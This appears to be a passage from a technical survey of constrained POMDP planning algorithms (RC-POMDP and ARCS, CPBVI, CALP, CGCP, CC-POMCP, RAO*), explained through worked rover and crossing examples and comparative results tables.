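Their model, the recursively constrained POMDP (RC-POMDP), has the same states, rewards and costs as a C-POMDP but applies a limit at every belief the policy can reach. That limit is the remaining cost allowance, the part of the original limit d that the agent has not yet spent:

d(h₀) = d

d(hₜ₊₁) = [ d(hₜ) − C(bₜ, aₜ) ] / γ

Here C(b, a) is the expected cost of action a under belief b. At every history hₜ that can occur, the expected discounted cost from then on must be at most d(hₜ).

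In the cave, driving up to the tunnels has no cost, so the allowance stays at 5 if γ = 1. After a reading of "rock", tunnel A has an expected cost of 8, so the rover may not enter it. A rover that drives up can therefore collect the reward of 12 only in the half of runs where it reads "no rock". Committing to tunnel B earns 10 with an expected cost of exactly 5, so it is the best policy under the new constraint. Its reward is 2 less than the best under the original limit. The new constraint can never increase the best reward, because it includes the original limit at the first step.

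An agent that replans must carry forward the unused part of its risk limit instead of resetting to the full limit each time. Suppose its total probability of failure is limited to 0.05, and it comes to three independent passages, each with a risk of 0.04. If the limit reset at each passage, the agent would cross all three, for a total risk of 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. If it carries the remainder forward, it has 0.01 left after the first passage and must stop.

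Dividing the remaining budget by γ adjusts it for the next step, where costs are discounted by a further factor of γ. With γ = 0.95, an agent that has a budget of 5 and incurs a cost of 2 has 3/0.95 ≈ 3.16 left. If the agent waits and incurs no cost, its budget grows. After 14 idle steps, a budget of 5 has become 10.25, enough to drive over rocks that are certainly there. Leaving the cost undiscounted avoids this problem, as it does the one with late failures.

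The allowance also records the cost expected at the time of each action. If the rover enters a tunnel after reading "no rock" and wrecks a wheel, the recursion deducts the expected cost of 2, not the actual cost of 10, even if the rover later notices the damage. Ho and colleagues accept this. Their constraint allows actual costs to exceed the limit only because the agent couldn't see the state, not because it chose a plan that it expected to exceed the limit.

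Two agents with the same belief may now have to act differently, since one may have used more of its allowance. The planner therefore works with the pair (b, d(h)) of belief and allowance. Ho and colleagues prove that this pair has the Markov property and that Bellman's principle holds for it. They also prove that if at least one policy satisfies the constraints, some deterministic policy is optimal. The crossing with Δ = 0.05 shows why choosing at random no longer helps. Going at once has an expected cost of 0.10, which would leave an allowance of −0.05, so the agent is not allowed to do it even in 4/9 of runs. It has to look first every time, which lowers the reward from 8.34 to 7.82.

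Bellman's principle can also be restored without the stricter constraint. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) keeps a single limit on the expectation and adds the current level of the constraint to the state. The planner then gives each possible outcome its own limit, and these limits must average to the current level. In the cave, it could assign a limit of 8 to the reading "rock" and 2 to "no rock", and the rover would enter tunnel A in both cases. Similarly, in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), the policy chooses at each step its budget for the next. A planner can therefore work backwards under either kind of limit, and the designer still has to decide whether a rover that has seen rock may go in.

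### ARCS, a search with an allowance at every node

Ho and colleagues compute policies for the new model with an algorithm called ARCS (Admissibility Recursively Constrained Search). ARCS first solves an ordinary POMDP for the policy with the lowest expected cost, which serves as a fallback wherever the search has not yet found a better one. It then builds a tree of possible histories. Each node stores a belief, the remaining allowance, upper and lower bounds on future reward and cost, and a number of steps for which the constraint is certain to hold.

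The algorithm repeats three operations:

- *Sampling* extends the tree from the root. Half of the time it follows the actions with the highest possible reward, and otherwise it chooses at random.
- *Backup* passes values from later nodes to earlier ones. At each node it selects the action with the highest guaranteed reward among those whose cost fits the allowance. If none fits, it takes the cheapest action and marks the node as having no guarantee.
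- *Pruning* removes nodes where even the lowest possible cost exceeds the allowance, and actions that can't beat an alternative known to satisfy the constraint.

If ARCS stops, its policy satisfies the constraint at every reachable belief, and its reward is within a chosen error ε of the best such policy's. But ARCS is not complete, meaning that it may run forever even when a solution exists. One reason is the cautious test at the edge of the search tree. To guarantee that the fallback policy satisfies the constraint indefinitely, ARCS assumes that the policy incurs its highest one-step cost at every step. Suppose that cost is 0.1, γ is 0.95 and the allowance is 1. The assumed total is 0.1/0.05 = 2, so the test fails, and ARCS can guarantee only 13 steps even if the fallback rarely incurs any cost. It then has to search deeper for nodes that pass, and may not find any. A failure bound requires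 an undiscounted cost, which makes the assumed total infinite unless the fallback carries no risk.

### What the stricter limit costs in reward

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with CGCP, an algorithm that enforces the limit only at the start, and with a version of CGCP that replans at every step. Their violation rate is the share of simulated runs in which the remaining allowance falls below zero. In the cave, a run counts as a violation if the rover enters tunnel A after reading "rock", because its remaining allowance becomes 5 − 8 = −3. This holds even though one in five of these runs has no rock and no damage. A trip after "no rock" doesn't count as a violation, but one in five causes 10 units of damage. The rate therefore measures how often the agent took on more expected cost than it had left, which is different from how often the actual damage exceeded the limit.

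| Problem and cost limit | CGCP: violation rate, reward | CGCP with replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample (the cave), 5 | 0.51, 12.00 | 0, 6.12 | 0, 10.00 |
| Tunnels, 1 | 0.50, 1.61 | 0.31, 1.22 | 0, 1.03 |
| RockSample(4,4), 1 | 0.51, 10.43 | 0.78, 1.68 | 0, 6.52 |
| RockSample(5,7), 1 | 0.41, 11.98 | 0.18, 9.64 | 0, 11.77 |
| RockSample(7,8), 1 | 0.36, 10.78 | 0.20, 11.17 | 0, 6.61 |

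Tunnels is a larger cave with three passages. The first gives the most reward but is rocky with probability 0.8, the second is rocky with probability 0.4, and the third is always clear but gives the least reward. CGCP takes the first passage 51% of the time even after observing rocks there. ARCS never takes it and chooses between the other two based on its observations, which lowers the reward by about 36%. In RockSample, a rover on a grid decides which rocks to sample, and the two numbers give the side length of the grid and the number of rocks.

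The constraint may not explain all of the loss in RockSample, which ranges from 2% to 39%. Ho and colleagues also ran the algorithms with a limit of 1,000, which excludes nothing. On RockSample(5,7), ARCS reached a reward of 14.9 in 300 seconds, while SARSOP, a standard solver for ordinary POMDPs, reached 23.9. ARCS searches more slowly because it has to treat the same belief as two cases when the allowances differ. RockSample(7,8) has about four times as many states, so a longer search might have found a better policy than the one that earned 6.61, though the experiments don't show how much better.

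Replanning lowered the reward in every problem except RockSample(7,8), where the difference was well within sampling error. Violations still occurred in four of the five problems, because each new plan limits only the average from that point on. Using the allowance only to guide the search doesn't prevent violations either. CPBVI, an older algorithm that does this, had a violation rate of 0.90 on Tunnels.

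### A multiplier for every history

ARCS does most of its computation before the run and needs a finite model. Larger problems require search during the run, where the difference between limiting cost at the start and at later beliefs takes another form. CC-POMCP, a constrained version of POMCP, uses one Lagrange multiplier for its whole search tree and adjusts it until the expected cost at the root meets the limit. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) gives a small problem in which this fails. The best plan takes one action first and a different one second. A large multiplier steers the search towards a cautious plan with little reward, and a small one steers it towards a plan that exceeds the limit, so the search neglects the best plan in both cases.

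Their remedy, recursive dual ascent, gives each history h its own multiplier. A new history starts with the multiplier of the one before it, and each simulation that passes through adjusts it:

λ(h) ← max( 0, λ(h) + α [ estimated cost from h on − remaining allowance ] )

The step size α determines how fast the multiplier changes. The allowance follows the same recursion as in an RC-POMDP, with costs estimated from the simulations. If the cost of the plans below h exceeds the allowance, λ(h) rises and the search there penalizes cost more heavily, without affecting branches that have plenty of allowance left.

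In a constrained version of the tiger problem, the agent with a single multiplier often opened a door at once. With separate multipliers it listened first, and the share of runs that exceeded the cost limit fell from 59% to 27%, but the average reward also fell, from −4.83 to −16.17. In a version of LightDark with a costly region to avoid, the share of runs over the limit fell from 10% to 2% and the reward hardly changed (30.3 and 28.0, each with a standard error of about 7.5). In the third test, which modeled carbon dioxide storage with a cost limit of zero, separate multipliers did not help. Stocco and colleagues explain that when no cost is acceptable anywhere, one large multiplier is right for every branch.

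They measure violations by the cost at the end of a run, so their percentages aren't comparable with the rates of Ho and colleagues. Their method guarantees nothing if the search stops early, and it may take longer to converge because each multiplier has to converge separately. They suggest using it to plan for RC-POMDPs during a run, where it would approximate the constraint at every belief without guaranteeing it.

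### When information does harm

In an ordinary POMDP, free information never makes an optimal agent worse off, because the agent can ignore it. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019) proves this for structural maintenance and finds exceptions only among suboptimal policies. In one exception, an operator repairs whenever an inspection shows the worst condition, and the operator's costs rise when a free, perfect inspection replaces one that is 96% accurate.

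When the limit holds at every belief, information can lower even an optimal agent's expected reward. Suppose that in the crossing the risk may not exceed Δ = 0.10 at any belief. An agent without a sensor may go at once, since its risk is exactly 0.10, and it earns 9 on average. Now suppose the agent gets a free sensor reading that it can't decline. After "clear" it goes. After "blocked" its risk would be 0.5, so it has to detour for 4, although going would earn 5 on average. Its expected reward is 8.82, which is 0.18 less than without the reading. If the same limit applied only at the start, the agent could go after either reading and still earn 9 on average.

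The cave has the same feature. Without the reading, tunnel A would have an expected cost of 5, and the constraint of Ho and colleagues would let the rover enter it for a reward of 12. With the reading, the highest reward it can get is 10.

Operations researchers met this problem long before anyone applied it to POMDPs. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gave an example of a chance-constrained problem in which sample information had negative value and perfect information was worth even less. The cave example gives a similar result if tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.3. A rover that enters blind then expects a cost of 3 and earns 12. With a sensor that is right 60% of the time, a reading of "rock" raises the expected cost only to 3.9, so the rover can still enter and earn 12. A perfect sensor would show rock in 30% of runs, and the limit would rule out the tunnel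 in each of them. The rover would then do better to commit to tunnel B for 10, which is 2 less than it earns with the poor sensor or none.

Blau's example started a long dispute. In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Charnes and Cooper complained that Blau drew philosophical conclusions from the anomaly without developing them in detail. Hogan, Morris and Thompson then criticized chance-constrained programming as a whole in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), calling it "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* that the example behind this criticism was wrong.

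Jagannathan tried in 1985 to remove the anomaly by introducing a utility function. The anomaly did not arise in the new problem, but LaValle objected, in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, that this problem was not equivalent to the old one and so could not refute Blau. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, reviewed the exchange and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. LaValle's objection holds for the crossing, because a penalty would make the reading harmless but would also change which policies are acceptable.

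The harm depends on whether the agent may commit itself in advance. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) studies a decision maker who departs from ordinary expected utility in a different way, judging each option by its worst expected value over several plausible probability distributions. The decision maker chooses how to respond to the information before it arrives and may choose to ignore it, so perfect information never has negative value. With a limit at the start, the agent in the crossing can commit in the same way, but with a limit at every belief it cannot, because the rule "go regardless" is no longer acceptable once the reading is "blocked".

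The loss of 0.18 also covers only reward. It leaves out the drop in failure probability from 0.10 to 0.01 that the reading brings, because risk up to the limit carries no penalty. If avoiding one failure outweighs 2 points of reward for the operator, the reading is worth having. With a slightly stricter limit of 0.09, an agent without a sensor has to detour and earns 4, so the reading raises its reward by 4.82.

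A limit at every belief can lead an agent, or its operator, to avoid information about the hidden state. When LOOK is free and optional and the bound is 0.10 at every belief, the planner chooses not to look, because a reading can only take away its permission to go. An operator under this rule has the same reason not to install the sensor. A designer can prevent this by making the reading compulsory and accepting the lower reward, or by setting the bound low enough that the agent may not go without looking.

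## Algorithms that bound expected cost

ARCS keeps the expected cost within an allowance at every belief, whereas most planners for constrained POMDPs limit only the average cost over all runs from the initial belief. Some of these planners work offline, computing a complete policy before the agent starts. Others work online, searching for the next action while the agent waits. In the crossing, a failure has a cost of 1 and nothing is discounted, so the failure bound Δ = 0.05 is also a limit on expected cost. Under that limit, the best policy mixes going at once with looking first and earns 8.34.

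### Reward and cost in pairs

Offline planners usually store the value of a plan as an α-vector, which holds the plan's expected reward for each state the run might start in. The value at a belief is the average of these numbers, weighted by the belief. Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008), in *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*, gave each plan a second vector for its expected cost. The crossing has these pairs:

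| Plan | Reward if clear / if blocked | Cost if clear / if blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Look, then follow the reading | 8.4 / 2.6 | 0 / 0.1 |
| Detour | 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 |

At the initial belief, looking first has a value of 0.9 × 8.4 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 7.82 and a cost of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The planner builds longer plans out of shorter ones. Each new plan consists of a first action and an existing plan for each observation that might follow. Since the number of possible plans grows rapidly with the number of steps, the planner prunes (discards) useless ones after every round.

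In an ordinary POMDP, a plan is kept if its expected reward is higher than that of every other plan at some belief. A linear program, which optimizes a weighted sum under linear constraints, can check this quickly. With a cost limit, the plan only has to beat the other plans that meet the limit at that belief, and which plans meet it depends on the belief. Isom and colleagues add a yes-or-no variable for each competing plan to track whether it meets the limit. This makes the check a mixed-integer program, whose solution time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. Isom and colleagues expect the method to suit only problems of modest size.

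Their example is a process that changes at some unknown time, with probability 0.01 at each step. The agent sees noisy readings and should raise an alarm soon after the change, with a false-alarm probability of at most 0.20. After four rounds of planning, the resulting rule raises the alarm once the probability that the change has happened exceeds 0.40, with an average delay of about four steps. Isom and colleagues prefer it to an older rule that waits until that probability reaches 0.80. But over a long run, the new rule would exceed the false-alarm limit. One reading can multiply the odds of a change by at most 4, so an agent that was below 0.40 before a reading can't get above about 0.73 after it, and at least 27% of its alarms would be false. The discrepancy probably arises because four rounds of planning count only the false alarms of the next four steps. Stopping this kind of planner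 early can make a policy look safer than it is.

Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs*, found two faults in the pruning step. One is that it requires every short plan to satisfy the whole cost limit by itself. Suppose the limit is 5 and some later plan costs 6 from any starting state. The planner discards that plan, even though it would add only 0.6 to the average cost if one run in ten reached it.

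The other fault is that the planner considers only deterministic policies. Isom and colleagues relied on theorems that such policies are sufficient in constrained problems with a continuum of states, since beliefs form a continuum. Kim and colleagues reply that the result they examined requires transitions to spread probability smoothly over the continuum. It doesn't apply to a POMDP, which starts at a single belief and jumps to one of a few others. In their counterexample, an action always has a cost of 1 but gives a reward of 1 only in a state that the process leaves with probability 0.1 per step. With γ = 0.9 and a cost limit of 0.95, a deterministic agent has to wait one step so that discounting reduces the cost to 0.9, and its expected reward is 0.81. An agent that acts at once with probability 0.95, and otherwise never acts, has an expected reward of 0.95.

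A correct pruning step removes a plan only if, at every belief, some mixture of the other plans earns at least as much reward at no greater cost. This condition is even harder to check. On the change-detection problem, which has three states, Kim and colleagues' planner completed at most five rounds with the correct test and six with the older one.

### Sampled beliefs and allowances

Point-based value iteration, a standard approximation for ordinary POMDPs, improves the plan only at a sample of beliefs and keeps one α-vector for each. With a cost limit, the best plan at a belief also depends on how much cost the agent may still incur. CPBVI, the constrained version by Kim and colleagues, therefore samples pairs (b, d) of a belief and a remaining cost allowance. For each pair, a small linear program chooses a probability wᵢ for every stored plan i:

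maximize Σᵢ wᵢ × (reward of plan i at b)

subject to Σᵢ wᵢ × (cost of plan i at b) ≤ d, with Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 and every wᵢ ≥ 0

With one cost limit, there is always a solution that uses at most two plans. The planner therefore stores at most two vector pairs per sample, and its running time grows only linearly with the number of steps.

After an action, CPBVI subtracts the expected cost from the allowance and gives every possible observation the same remainder. Kim and colleagues would prefer to let the remainder differ between observations, but the number of combinations would then explode again. In the crossing, the equal split wastes part of the allowance. After LOOK, the agent is allowed a risk of 0.05 whichever reading it gets, but it needs only 0.012 after "clear". After "blocked", it uses the full 0.05 to go in one case out of ten, which raises the expected reward there from 4 to 4.1. If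 the planner samples no other allowance at the start, its policy is worth 8.28 instead of 8.34. Sampling more allowances can reduce this loss.

Kim and colleagues tested CPBVI on a dialogue system that sells flight tickets between three cities and mishears the customer 20% of the time. The problem has 1,945 states, 16 actions and 18 observations. The system loses 1 point per turn, and a wrong ticket has a cost of 1. With 50 sampled pairs, CPBVI produced policies that asked more questions when the limit on wrong tickets was stricter. However, CPBVI doesn't guarantee that the limit holds, because it estimates the cost of a plan from the sampled beliefs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the true cost can be higher, and suggest replacing the estimate with an upper bound where violations would be serious.

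### A linear program over all beliefs

Another offline method computes the whole policy with one linear program. Its variables are the occupancies y(b, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent has belief b and takes action a. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these variables, so a cost limit is one more linear constraint. The remaining constraints ensure that the agent leaves each belief as often as it arrives there. The probability of action a at belief b is y(b, a) divided by the sum of the occupancies at b.

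The crossing has only three beliefs at which the agent must act, so the program is small enough to solve exactly. At the start, the occupancies are 4/9 for GO and 5/9 for LOOK. After looking, the agent sees "clear" and goes in 0.82 × 5/9 ≈ 45.6% of all runs, and sees "blocked" and detours in 10%. The total risk is 0.1 × 0.444 + 0.0122 × 0.456 = 0.05.

Most problems have too many reachable beliefs for this. *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues, presents an algorithm called CALP that uses a limited set of beliefs, including certainty about each state. CALP replaces any other belief with a weighted mixture of beliefs from the set. It then adds some of the replaced beliefs to the set and solves the linear program again.

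This substitution gives the agent knowledge it doesn't have. In the first round on the crossing, the set contains only the initial belief and the certain ones, so a belief of 0.5 after "blocked" becomes an equal chance of knowing that the passage is clear or knowing that it is blocked. The program therefore values LOOK as if it revealed the truth, with a reward of 8.4 and no risk, which is the same error that QMDP makes. The resulting policy goes at once in half of all runs and looks in the rest, for a predicted reward of 8.7 and a predicted risk of 0.05. But after "blocked", an agent following this policy has to pick one of the two certain beliefs at random, so it goes half the time. It fails in 5.5% of the runs in which it looks and in 7.7% of all runs. The error disappears when the planner adds the two beliefs that follow LOOK to the set.

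Poupart and colleagues prove that the predicted reward is an upper bound on the best achievable reward. The actual cost may be above or below the limit. Because the policy has finitely many internal states, CALP can compute the policy's exact reward and cost by solving a set of linear equations. If the cost is too high, CALP lowers the limit in the program until the exact cost is within the original limit. Lowering the limit would not be enough in the first round on the crossing, since even with a limit of zero the agent would always look and fail in 5.5% of runs. Computing the exact cost would still reveal the problem before anyone used the policy.

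Given unlimited time, CALP comes as close to the best policy as the designer requires. Poupart and colleagues compared it with CPBVI on nine problems, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. CALP found a policy within the cost limit for all nine, while CPBVI found one for only four. CALP reached the optimum on three, including the 1,945-state ticket problem. But on a robot navigation problem with only 36 states, its policy earned a reward of 0 and the upper bound was 2.49, so a much better policy may exist.

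Both algorithms discount costs as well as rewards, so in the change-detection problem a cost limit of 0.20 allows the probability of a false alarm to be above 0.20.

### Mixing ordinary plans

Any ordinary POMDP solver can handle a penalized problem, but a fixed penalty weight can't select a mixture of two plans. Column generation uses the solver to find the plans and a small linear program to choose the mixture. Walraven and Spaan (2018), in *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs*, credit Yost and Washburn with applying this method to constrained POMDPs in 2000.

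The linear program uses only two numbers for each plan, its expected reward and its expected cost. It assigns probabilities to the plans found so far so that the average reward is as high as possible and the average cost stays within the limit. Its solution also shows how much more reward the agent could get per unit of extra cost allowance. The solver uses this figure as the multiplier λ in the next round, when it looks for the plan with the highest reward minus λ times cost. If that plan is new, the solver adds it to the program. The search starts with the lowest-cost plan, which in the crossing example is to detour.

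With Δ = 0.05, the first two rounds go as follows:

| Round | λ | Plan from the solver | Upper bound | Best mixture afterwards | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Go | 9 | 1/2 go, 1/2 detour | 6.50 |
| 2 | 50 | Look first | 9.82 | 4/9 go, 5/9 look first | 8.34 |

In round 1, the program contains only the detour, which uses none of the allowance. Extra allowance would add nothing, so λ is 0 and the solver adds going, the plan with the highest reward. In round 2, the program can mix going and detouring. Raising Δ by 0.01 would let the agent go in another 10% of runs and earn 0.5 more, so λ becomes 0.5/0.01 = 50. With this λ, looking first is worth 7.82 − 50 × 0.01 = 7.32 and the other two plans are worth 4 each, so the solver adds looking first. The program's best mixture is then the known optimum.

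The planner can verify this because the maximum of the Lagrangian at each λ is an upper bound on the best reward within the limit. At the new multiplier, 13.1, the bound falls to 8.34, which equals the mixture's reward, so no policy within the limit earns more and the planner can stop.

Walraven and Spaan prove that with an exact solver and a fixed number of steps, the procedure always ends at an optimal solution. But each round requires solving a whole POMDP, which exact solvers can do only for small problems. Their algorithm, CGCP, therefore uses a point-based solver with a time limit and allows it more time when the multiplier stops changing. It then converts the result into a policy graph, in which each node has one action and, for each observation, an arrow to the next node. The graph may behave slightly differently from the solver's policy, but the planner can calculate the graph's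 reward and cost exactly without listing all histories.

As a result, CGCP can be stopped early and still satisfy the limit. Every plan in the program has a known cost, so every mixture the program selects meets the limit as long as the lowest-cost plan does. If the planner had to stop after round 1 in the crossing, the agent would earn 6.5 with a failure probability of exactly 0.05, and the upper bound of 9 would show that it was missing at most 2.5 in reward. These guarantees assume that the model is correct, and they apply only to the average over runs.

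Walraven and Spaan compared CGCP with a finite-horizon version of CALP. A robot in a maze had ten steps to reach a goal worth 1,000 points, with a limit on its expected number of moves. Both planners solved the two smallest mazes exactly. In a larger one, with a limit of one move on average, CGCP earned 60.2, which was 0.01 below its upper bound, whereas CALP earned 46.7. In the largest, with a limit of four moves, CGCP earned 240 and CALP 89. CGCP's policy was the best known after about 1,000 seconds, but it may not have been very good, because the optimum could still be as high as 342.

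The method also extends to several agents that share a budget but otherwise act independently, because the solver can plan for each agent separately using the same λ. In the exact algorithm's final solution, at most one agent needs to choose its plan at random. With n agents, the program has n + 1 constraints, so a solution needs at most n + 1 nonzero probabilities, and each agent uses at least one, leaving at most one extra. Walraven and Spaan planned the maintenance of up to six bridges over 24 steps and came within about 0.5% of the upper bound in every case. With six bridges and the tightest budget, expected spending equalled the limit of 572, but its standard deviation was 82, so an authority with a strict annual budget would overspend in many years.

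### Search during the run

An offline planner has to prepare for every belief the agent might reach. An online planner considers only what could follow from the current belief, and it can work with a simulator instead of a full table of probabilities. The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible histories from simulated runs. In the account of Kong and Indelman, each simulation has four stages:

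- *Selection.* The planner draws a state from the current belief and follows the tree from the root, choosing an action at each node and simulating the observation.
- *Expansion.* When it reaches a history that isn't in the tree yet, it adds a node.
- *Simulation.* A simple default policy completes the run from there.
- *Backup.* The planner adds the resulting reward to the averages of all the actions it took on the way.

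When choosing an action, the planner gives a larger bonus to those it has tried less often. A common bonus is κ √(ln N(h) / N(h, a)), where N(h) is the number of visits to history h, N(h, a) is the number of times the planner chose action a there, and κ is a constant. After 1,000 visits, an action with 10 trials has a bonus of 0.83κ and one with 800 trials has a bonus of 0.09κ. An action that did badly at first therefore gets more chances, but the planner uses most of its simulations on promising actions.

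CC-POMCP, which Lee and colleagues published in 2018, adds a cost limit to this search. Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent*, describe how it works. Each node stores an average cost Q_C(h, a) besides the average reward Q(h, a), and the planner chooses the action with the highest

Q(h, a) − λ Q_C(h, a) + κ √(ln N(h) / N(h, a))

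After each simulation, it takes the action a that currently looks best at the root, without the bonus, and adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max( 0, λ + α [ Q_C(b, a) − d ] )

Here b is the current belief, d is the cost limit and α is a step size. When time runs out, the planner collects the actions whose penalized values are close to the highest. A linear program then computes the probability of taking each one.

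Suppose the estimates in the crossing are already exact, λ starts at 0 and α is fixed at 10. GO is the best action at first, and its cost of 0.10 exceeds the limit by 0.05, so λ rises by 0.5 after each simulation. After 27 simulations λ passes 13.1, and LOOK becomes the best action. The cost of LOOK is 0.04 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.4 and GO is soon best again. From then on λ stays close to 13.1. Four rises of 0.5 balance five falls of 0.4, so GO is the best action in four updates out of nine, which is also the probability of going at once in the optimal mixture.

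If the agent had to act after 20 simulations, λ would be only 10. The agent would go at once and fail with probability 0.10, twice the bound. Real estimates are also noisy. There is a 12% chance that the first 20 simulations of GO include no failure, in which case λ wouldn't have risen at all. Starting λ at a high value would make an interrupted search more cautious, but wouldn't guarantee that the agent meets the limit. CC-POMCP meets it only as the number of simulations grows without bound. Its advantage is that it can handle large problems, because the number of states has little effect on a simulator. Jamgochian and colleagues report that it outperforms CALP in large state spaces.

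### Continuous observations and actions

CC-POMCP needs a limited number of actions and observations. If the observation is a real number, such as a distance, almost every simulation produces a new observation and therefore a new node, so the tree never grows deeper than one step. Progressive widening lets the planner add a branch to a node only while the node has at most k Nᵃ branches, where N is the number of visits to the node and k and a are constants. Otherwise, the planner reuses an existing branch, which allows the tree to grow deeper. With k = 1 and a = 0.5, a node has about 10 branches after 100 visits and 100 after 10,000.

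With widening alone, each observation node beyond the first step would contain only the state that created it, so the planner would treat the state as known. Jamgochian and colleagues combine the multiplier update with two existing remedies for this. CPOMCPOW gradually collects weighted states at each node, and CPFT-DPW runs a small particle filter there. They also test CPOMCP-DPW, which uses neither remedy.

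| Planner | LightDark: reward, cost (limit 0.1) | Van der Pol Tag: reward, cost (limit 2.5) | Spillpoint: reward, cost (limit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW | 17.1, 0.090 | 24.5, 1.57 | 3.93, 0.001 |
| CPFT-DPW | 51.9, 0.044 | −0.6, 1.05 | 4.19, 0.001 |
| CPOMCP-DPW | −6.5, 0.000 | 12.5, 1.71 | 3.17, 0.001 |

This version of LightDark has a cliff just beyond the light, and each step past the cliff incurs a cost of 1. In Van der Pol Tag, the agent chases a moving target and incurs a cost for accurate observations. Spillpoint is a carbon dioxide storage problem in which no leak is acceptable. The planners kept the average cost within the limit on LightDark and Van der Pol Tag. On Spillpoint, the reported cost was 0.001 rather than zero, and it comes from only ten simulations. No planner was best on every problem. CPFT-DPW earned three times as much reward as CPOMCPOW on LightDark, but its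 reward on Van der Pol Tag was negative.

Jamgochian and colleagues also compared CPOMCPOW on LightDark with its unconstrained counterpart, POMCPOW, which subtracted a fixed weight times the cost from the reward. They tried a range of weights, with 100 runs for each. The constrained planner achieved a reward of 17.1 at a cost of 0.090, a higher reward than any fixed-weight result or mixture of those results at the same cost. They conclude that a constrained planner can achieve more reward at a given cost, without the designer having to search for a weight.

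The second conclusion is safer than the first. The duality argument shows that, with exact planning, no policy can earn more reward at the same expected cost than the best mixture of policies that are each optimal for some penalty weight. The constrained planner's lead must therefore come from the approximate search, from gaps between the weights tested or from chance. CPFT-DPW also earned a reward of 51.9 at half the cost, so the choice of search method made a larger difference than one could tell from a reward of 17.1.

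Another of their experiments concerns how the planner passes costs up the search tree. The standard search averages cost over all simulations through a node, including those that tried a bad action only to explore it. This overestimates the risk of earlier actions, because the real agent would avoid the bad one. At the start of LightDark, moving 5 units towards the light is safe because the agent can still turn back, but the standard search estimated its cost at 0.32, more than three times the limit. When Jamgochian and colleagues instead passed up the cost of the lowest-cost action at each node, the estimate fell to 0.00 and the planner chose the move.

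This correction can instead underestimate risk, because the agent won't always take the lowest-risk action. In the crossing, DETOUR is available after either reading, so the planner would estimate the risk of LOOK at zero. But the best plan after looking is to go if the reading is "clear", which has a risk of 0.01. With a bound of 0.005, the planner would wrongly accept this plan.

Widening can also miss dangers entirely. If 1% of observations lead to a costly part of the tree and a node has only 10 observation branches, there is about a 90% chance that none of them leads there. Jamgochian and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with the lack of any guarantee when the search stops early.

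A hierarchical version of the search, COBeTS, makes the tree shallower by planning with options instead of single actions. An option is a ready-made controller for a stretch of behaviour, such as driving to the light and stopping there. A trip of 20 moves might take only two or three options, so the same number of simulations covers more of the tree. Options can also make the search safe to interrupt. If the designer has shown that each option stays within a fixed share of the cost limit, the planner can rule out any sequence whose shares add up to more than the limit, however few simulations it has run. Without such proven options, staying within the limit again depends on the multiplier and the estimated costs.

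## Algorithms that bound the probability of failure

The algorithms for expected cost can also enforce a failure bound if the designer writes failure as an undiscounted cost. Other planners compute the failure probability directly. They count only the first failure in a run, so future risk matters only in runs that have not yet failed.

### Risk now and risk later

RAO*, the search algorithm of Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana and colleagues, uses a recursion for the failure probability, er(b). Let a be the action that a plan takes at belief b, and let r be the probability that this action fails at once. The plan either fails now, with probability r, or survives the step, with probability 1 − r, and may fail later:

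er(b) = r + (1 − r) × Σₒ P̃(o) er(b̃ₒ)

The tilde marks quantities that the planner computes from surviving runs only. The planner obtains b̃ₒ by removing the states in which a fails, rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and then updating them for the action and the observation o. P̃(o) is the probability of o among surviving runs. The recursion ends after the last step, where er is zero. It is exact and doesn't require failures at different steps to be independent.

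A planner that reused the original belief after a safe step would count the same danger twice, as with the two trips through one passage, where the total came to 0.19 instead of 0.1. The error grows with the number of steps. Suppose a machine has a hidden fault with probability 0.1, and the fault causes a failure half of the time at each step. The first step has a risk of 0.05. Among the machines that survive it, the probability of a fault is 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053, and it keeps falling with every further safe step. Over ten steps, the true risk is just under 0.1, because a machine without the fault never fails. A planner that used the original belief at every step would calculate 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40 and might reject a plan that is well within its bound.

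If a run continues after a failure, the planner has to keep two beliefs, one based on all runs for calculating rewards and one based only on runs that have not failed yet for calculating risk. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that the two calculations then use different probabilities for the same observations, which they consider a serious complication for algorithms. In the example, suppose a faulty machine always shows a warning light after the first step, even if it has failed. The light then comes on in 10% of all runs but in only 5.3% of the runs without a failure.

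### Discarding plans that are too risky

RAO* starts at the initial belief and builds a graph of the beliefs that could follow. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) calls it a hypergraph, since a single action leads to several beliefs, one for each observation. For beliefs it hasn't expanded yet, the planner uses optimistic estimates of future reward, which are never too low, and of future risk, which are never too high. It repeatedly finds the best plan according to these estimates and expands it, until the best plan has no beliefs left to expand.

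The planner can use the risk estimate to discard actions early. If the total risk from b may not exceed Δ, the recursion limits the average risk of the beliefs that follow to (Δ − r)/(1 − r). To find the most risk that the plan may take after observation o, the planner subtracts the least possible risk after all the other observations from this limit, then divides the result by P̃(o).

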